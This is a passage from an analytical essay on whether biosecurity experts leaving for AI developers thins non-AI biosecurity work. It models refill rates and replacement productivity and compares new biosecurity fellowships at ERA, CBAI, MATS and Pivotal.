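| Half the posts refilled, little of the new work useful | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 19.5 |
| As the first, but half would have left anyway | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −3 |

In the first example, 30 people leave and employers refill 24 posts. The replacements are half as productive, so they do the work of 12 experienced people, leaving the field 18 short. The movers' new jobs still contribute 12 people's worth of work to biosecurity, which reduces the net loss to 6. In the second example, the replacements do only 7.5 people's work and the new jobs contribute 3, so the net loss is 19.5. The third example has a net gain of 3 because half the movers were leaving anyway. This cuts the loss before counting the new jobs from 18 to 9, while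 all 30 movers' new jobs still contribute 12 people's worth of work.

The dispute over scarcity is mostly about b, the share of vacated posts that are refilled, and q, a replacement's output relative to their predecessor's. If people are scarce at every level, both are low. If only jobs are scarce, both are high, and a departure mainly opens a job for someone else. If beginners are plentiful but experienced people are rare, b is high and q is low. Suppose employers refill all 30 posts with people who do three-tenths as much, and c and s stay as in the first example. The loss is then 9, which is more than in the first example even though no post is empty. As these replacements gain experience, the loss shrinks, and it reaches zero once they produce six-tenths as much as their predecessors. The loss from experienced people leaving may therefore be largest in the first few years.

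The value of b is easy to overstate, because hiring from another biosecurity employer leaves a vacancy there. A refilled post should count only if someone from outside the field eventually fills that vacancy. A post may also be empty because the employer found nobody suitable or because it ran out of money, and training more people would help only in the first case.

The value of s depends partly on what counts as biosecurity. Since thinning is about work outside AI, s should include only what people doing that work can use, such as a better way of screening DNA orders or a warning that reaches a health ministry. Someone could reasonably count all testing of AI for biological misuse as biosecurity and set s close to 1, which would give a gain of 12 in the first example, but that answers a different question from whether work outside AI is thinning.

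The formula treats specialists as interchangeable, so losing six people counts the same whether they came from six large agencies or one small laboratory. It also does not count newcomers who enter biology through AI and later take a biosecurity job elsewhere.

Almost none of the terms has good evidence behind it:

- For N there are documented cases but no total.
- For c the best evidence is the White House staff cuts, which suggest that some American officials would have lost their posts anyway. Outside the White House, there seems to be no survey that asks movers what they would otherwise have done.
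- For b there are isolated cases, such as SecureBio's replacement of the head of its AI group from within, but no refill rate.
- For q nobody appears to have measured how much less a replacement does, or how quickly the gap closes.
- For s, published tests and screening tools show that some movers produce work others can use. What share of their time this takes is unknown.

Better evidence on s would be the most useful. Starting from the values in the first example, raising s by 0.1 reduces the loss by 3 people. Raising q by 0.1 reduces it by 2.4, raising b by 0.1 reduces it by 1.5, and lowering c by 0.1 reduces it by 1.8. A short anonymous survey of biologists at AI developers could provide estimates of both s and c.

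### What the new fellowships train people to do

Several organisations have begun short biosecurity fellowships, though they cover different kinds of work. When Abbey wrote, she knew of a handful of programmes on AI and biology but little training in the four defences. Two programmes have since offered more training in those defences.

ERA, a research-fellowship organisation in Cambridge, England, ran one of the earlier programmes on AI and biology. The first class met from January to March 2026. The projects suggested in ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* include tests for AI models, rules for dual-use AI tools, studies of how AI changes biological threats, and the use of AI to reduce risk through early warning and contact tracing. A later listing, *AIxBio Research Fellowship*, describes what is probably the same programme, now ten weeks long. The fellowship pays the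 equivalent of £34,125 a year, or £656 a week, the same weekly rate as before.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), in Massachusetts, also focuses on AI and biology. Tessa and Anemone reported in June that two of its fellows had recently joined Active Site, where they might work on DNA synthesis as well as AI.

MATS, the AI safety training programme, began its first biosecurity track in September 2026. Fellows receive a monthly stipend of $5,000 and a monthly computing budget of $8,000 (MATS, 2026). The computing budget is more useful for running AI models than for physical work such as testing masks, and most of the track's projects involve AI. Projects cover testing models for dangerous scientific abilities, working with Active Site's data from a new 2026 study of novices, and DNA screening with Fourth Eon Biosecurity. SecureBio's AI team offers a project on how much harmless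 knowledge a model loses when its developer removes dangerous material from its training data.

Other MATS fellows work on physical defences, including shelters, improvised equipment and stockpiles of protective equipment. MATS's *Evan Fields* describes a project with SecureBio's detection group to test whether an experimental method of flagging unusual genetic sequences would add anything to existing ones. These projects could bring people from an AI programme into work for which Coefficient Giving says there is too little training.

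Pivotal, a London organisation best known for AI safety fellowships, has gone furthest in that direction. Its Frontier Biodefense Fellowship ran from 3 August to 2 October and planned to take at least 20 fellows (Pivotal, 2026). AI and biology is only one of its eight project areas, and the others include all four defences. Coefficient Giving recommended a grant for the fellowship, which provides some of the training the funder had asked for.

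| Programme | Length and pay | AI-related training | Training in the four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 8 weeks, £5,250 | Model tests, governance, threat studies | Early warning |
| CBAI | Not stated | AI and biosecurity research | None named |
| MATS | 10 weeks, $5,000 a month | Most projects | Protective equipment, shelters, detection |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, £6,000–£8,000 | One of eight areas | All four |

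Pivotal believes the "talent gap" in biodefence is so large that even one class of fellows matters a lot. It may be right about people who can start projects. It was looking for experienced engineers, founders and policy researchers as well as students, and someone who has run a supply chain for ten years could be useful to a stockpiling project fairly quickly. But a nine-week fellowship won't turn a graduate into a senior virologist. A beginner who finished the fellowship in October 2026 and went straight into a technical CBRN job would not have the eight years' experience OpenAI wants until late 2034. For jobs like that, fellowships mostly add beginners, who may not be the people in short supply.

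Braithwaite, who runs the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and helped set up the ERA programme, wrote in spring 2026 that around half of the programme's first class already had biosecurity jobs. The fellowship had ended only in March, and such quick hiring would count against the idea that beginners can't find work. But she did not give the size of the class, say how many already had such jobs when they applied, or separate AI testing jobs from other biosecurity jobs. If most of the fellows now test AI models, the programme has eased the competition for those jobs but has added few people to the work on masks, clean air and vaccines.
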